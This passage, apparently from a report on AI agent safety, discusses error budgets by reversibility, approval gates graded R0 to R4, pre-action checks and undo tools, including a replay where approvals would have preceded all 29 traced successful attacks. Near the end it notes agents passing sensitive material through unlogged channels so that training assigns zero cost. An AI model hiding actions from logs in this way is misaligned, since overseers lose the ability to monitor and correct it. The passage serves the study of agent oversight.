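- For errors that are cheap to reverse, such as formatting slips, the company keeps the average of one per 100 tasks.
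- For errors that it can only compensate for, such as a mistaken order that incurs a cancellation fee, it sets a lower average and a maximum loss per task.
- For actions that nobody can undo, it sets no budget. The agent can't take them without a person's approval.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) uses a similar division and argues that only changing the tools, not improving the model or prompt, can make an irreversible action easier to undo. If the company's "delete" command hid a database for 30 days before erasing it, a mistaken deletion would move from the third group to the first, provided somebody noticed in time.

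Waghmare and Sufi (2026) stress in *Can You Undo It?* that reversibility isn't the same as severity. A day-long outage of a hospital database can do terrible harm even if every record comes back, while a typo in a sent email is permanent but hardly matters. The company would therefore also need strict limits on serious but reversible errors, and some way to exempt trivial permanent ones from approval.

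### Budgets and checks before each action

One tool from robotics that transfers well to agents is including the remaining budget in the state, as *Sauté RL* does. An agent that has already given away £40 of a £50 allowance can then be more careful for the rest of the task. This works best for money, because the agent can look up a price before spending but usually can't look up how much harm a command will do.

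The other approach is to check each action before it happens. *FinHarness* (2026) marks certain financial tools as irreversible, including those for transferring funds and signing contracts, and reviews each proposed action before the agent can carry it out. *POLAR* (2026) works out the steps that would undo an action, so somebody can inspect them before approving the action.

Waghmare and Sufi grade an agent's actions from R0, which includes reading data, to R4, which includes sending information to outsiders. Their system asks for approval of actions graded R2 or higher. Once the agent has read data, the system treats sending anything out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where the system would have asked for approval. It would have asked before the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular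 action, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have done so in 18.

However, it would also have triggered 1,904 approval requests during 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 per run. People who have to approve that many harmless actions may stop reading the requests.

Robots can also learn to undo their mistakes. In *Learning to Undo* (2025), a system that estimated whether actions were reversible and rolled back bad ones had over 99% fewer catastrophic failures in two small simulated environments. Shared software often can't restore an earlier state perfectly, as a simulator can. Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later edits, and that dropping a database table the agent had created erased a row somebody else had since added.

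### No list of unsafe states

Checking each action in advance works only if the system can identify which actions are dangerous. A robot simulator can supply that information. Huang and colleagues link actions and the properties of household objects to eight kinds of hazard, so their software can check any plan automatically. Real homes are less predictable than simulated ones, but the same laws of physics apply in all of them.

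In open-ended software, the same command can be harmless on a test copy and disastrous on the live system. Waghmare and Sufi's attempt to catalogue 536 tools shows how hard it is to make a reliable list. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample with an AI assistant, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the catalogue, and 67 of the others were more cautious than the catalogue's. Some of the disagreement was about definitions, such as whether to count notifications that other people might see, but there were also plain mistakes. For example, the assistant rated a browser search tool as read-only because it overlooked an option to save the results to a file.

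Whether an action is reversible can depend on the circumstances, even when the list that includes it is generally correct. The catalogue described saving a change in Git, a system for tracking versions of code, as fully reversible. But in tests, the standard way of undoing it did not restore everything if the user had been in the middle of merging two versions.

The record of the agent's actions can also be incomplete. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* warns that agents may pass sensitive material to one another through internal channels or make tool calls that nobody logs. Training would then assign those episodes zero cost, and the multiplier would fall.
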